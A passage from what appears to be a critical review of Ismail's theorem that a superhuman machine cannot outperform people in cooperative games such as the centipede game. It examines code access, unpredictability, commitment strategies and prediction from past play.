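Giving selected researchers access would not satisfy the theorem's assumption, which is about the person who plays against M. A regulator's study of the machine's code does not help someone negotiating with the machine unless the regulator tells them what the machine would do. The 2022 proposal comes closer, but publishing research or code would still not tell most people how to respond. With the first repair, they would also need to know the machine's random draws.

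Access also wouldn't make the machine less capable. If a company publishes the code of a chess engine, anyone who runs a copy can tie with the engine on average, but the engine will still beat everyone who plays without a copy. Whether openness is a good policy therefore depends on what people can do with the information and on the risks of releasing it, which the theorem doesn't measure.

### The limits Ismail concedes

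Ismail acknowledges that the proof depends on one example, the centipede game. He replies that the game is well studied and that people cooperate in it despite the theoretical prediction, so he does not consider it a "pathological" case. He thinks the proof could extend to other games where cooperation is crucial, and the favour game gives this extension some support. He also notes that the model leaves out interactions among several machines and several people. The superhuman machine is a theoretical construct, and he makes no claim about whether or when anyone could build one.

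Even if its proof were sound, the theorem would be limited in another way, because a machine fails Ismail's definition if H outperforms it in a single game, though it could still outperform H in many others. The 2023 version goes beyond this result when it concludes that, under the assumptions, M cannot surpass H in two-person general-sum games. A machine could fall short in one centipede game and still outperform people in most negotiations, so the theorem offers little reassurance about the risks of advanced AI.

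### What unpredictability adds

The proof does not need unpredictability. Ismail uses it to conclude that M is not giving a best response to H, but he also derives this from the fact that the game would end at node 1 if both players gave best responses. Unpredictability would not establish the conclusion anyway, since M could fail to predict H and still choose a best response by luck.

The 2022 version supports the assumption with a separate result from Ismail (2022), *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*. He distinguishes two kinds of rationality. A subjectively rational player plays the best response to what they believe the other player will do. An objectively rational player makes the best use of everything they know, including the fact that the other player will correctly anticipate their choice. He proves that in some games the players can't all know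 that everyone is rational in both senses and has correct beliefs.

In one of his examples, Ann and Bob want to meet, but Ann prefers a café and Bob prefers a park. If Ann knows that Bob will correctly foresee her choice and respond to it, she should go to the café. By the same reasoning, Bob should go to the park. They then miss each other, so at least one of them was wrong about the other. This problem doesn't arise in two-person zero-sum games, because the best strategy against someone who anticipates you is the one with the best worst case, and two such strategies form an equilibrium.

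The conflict arises because Ann and Bob each choose as if the other will follow. It disappears if only one of them leads. Ann can go to the café, correctly expecting Bob to join her, and Bob can correctly expect to find her there. Ismail infers that if H has access to M and M is rational, M can't predict H. This doesn't follow for a committed M, which can predict H's reply, as in the four-node game. In Ismail's terms, an M that chooses its best commitment is objectively rational and has correct beliefs, but it may not be subjectively rational, because it might do better by changing its strategy once H has responded.

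In the 40-node example, too, M can predict H's only best response without any information about H's brain. When moving first, H can still surprise M by stopping at node 1, but a rational player would not, because H would then get 2 instead of about 32. H might gain from a reputation for refusing unfavourable terms, since M would then have to commit to stopping less often, but this works only if M can predict the refusal.

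Ismail suggests that physics might keep H unpredictable. The no-cloning theorem says that nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, so if the brain depends on quantum mechanics, copying it could be difficult or impossible. But M doesn't need a copy of someone's brain to predict their choice at a few nodes. It could use records of how that person or similar people have played before.

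Controlling such records could still protect people who can't read the machine's strategy. Suppose M moves second in the four-node game and learns from past games that a particular first mover always continues at nodes 1 and 3. M can then continue at node 2 and stop at node 4, so that M gets 6 and the first mover gets 3. A first mover who could read this plan would stop at node 3 and get 4.
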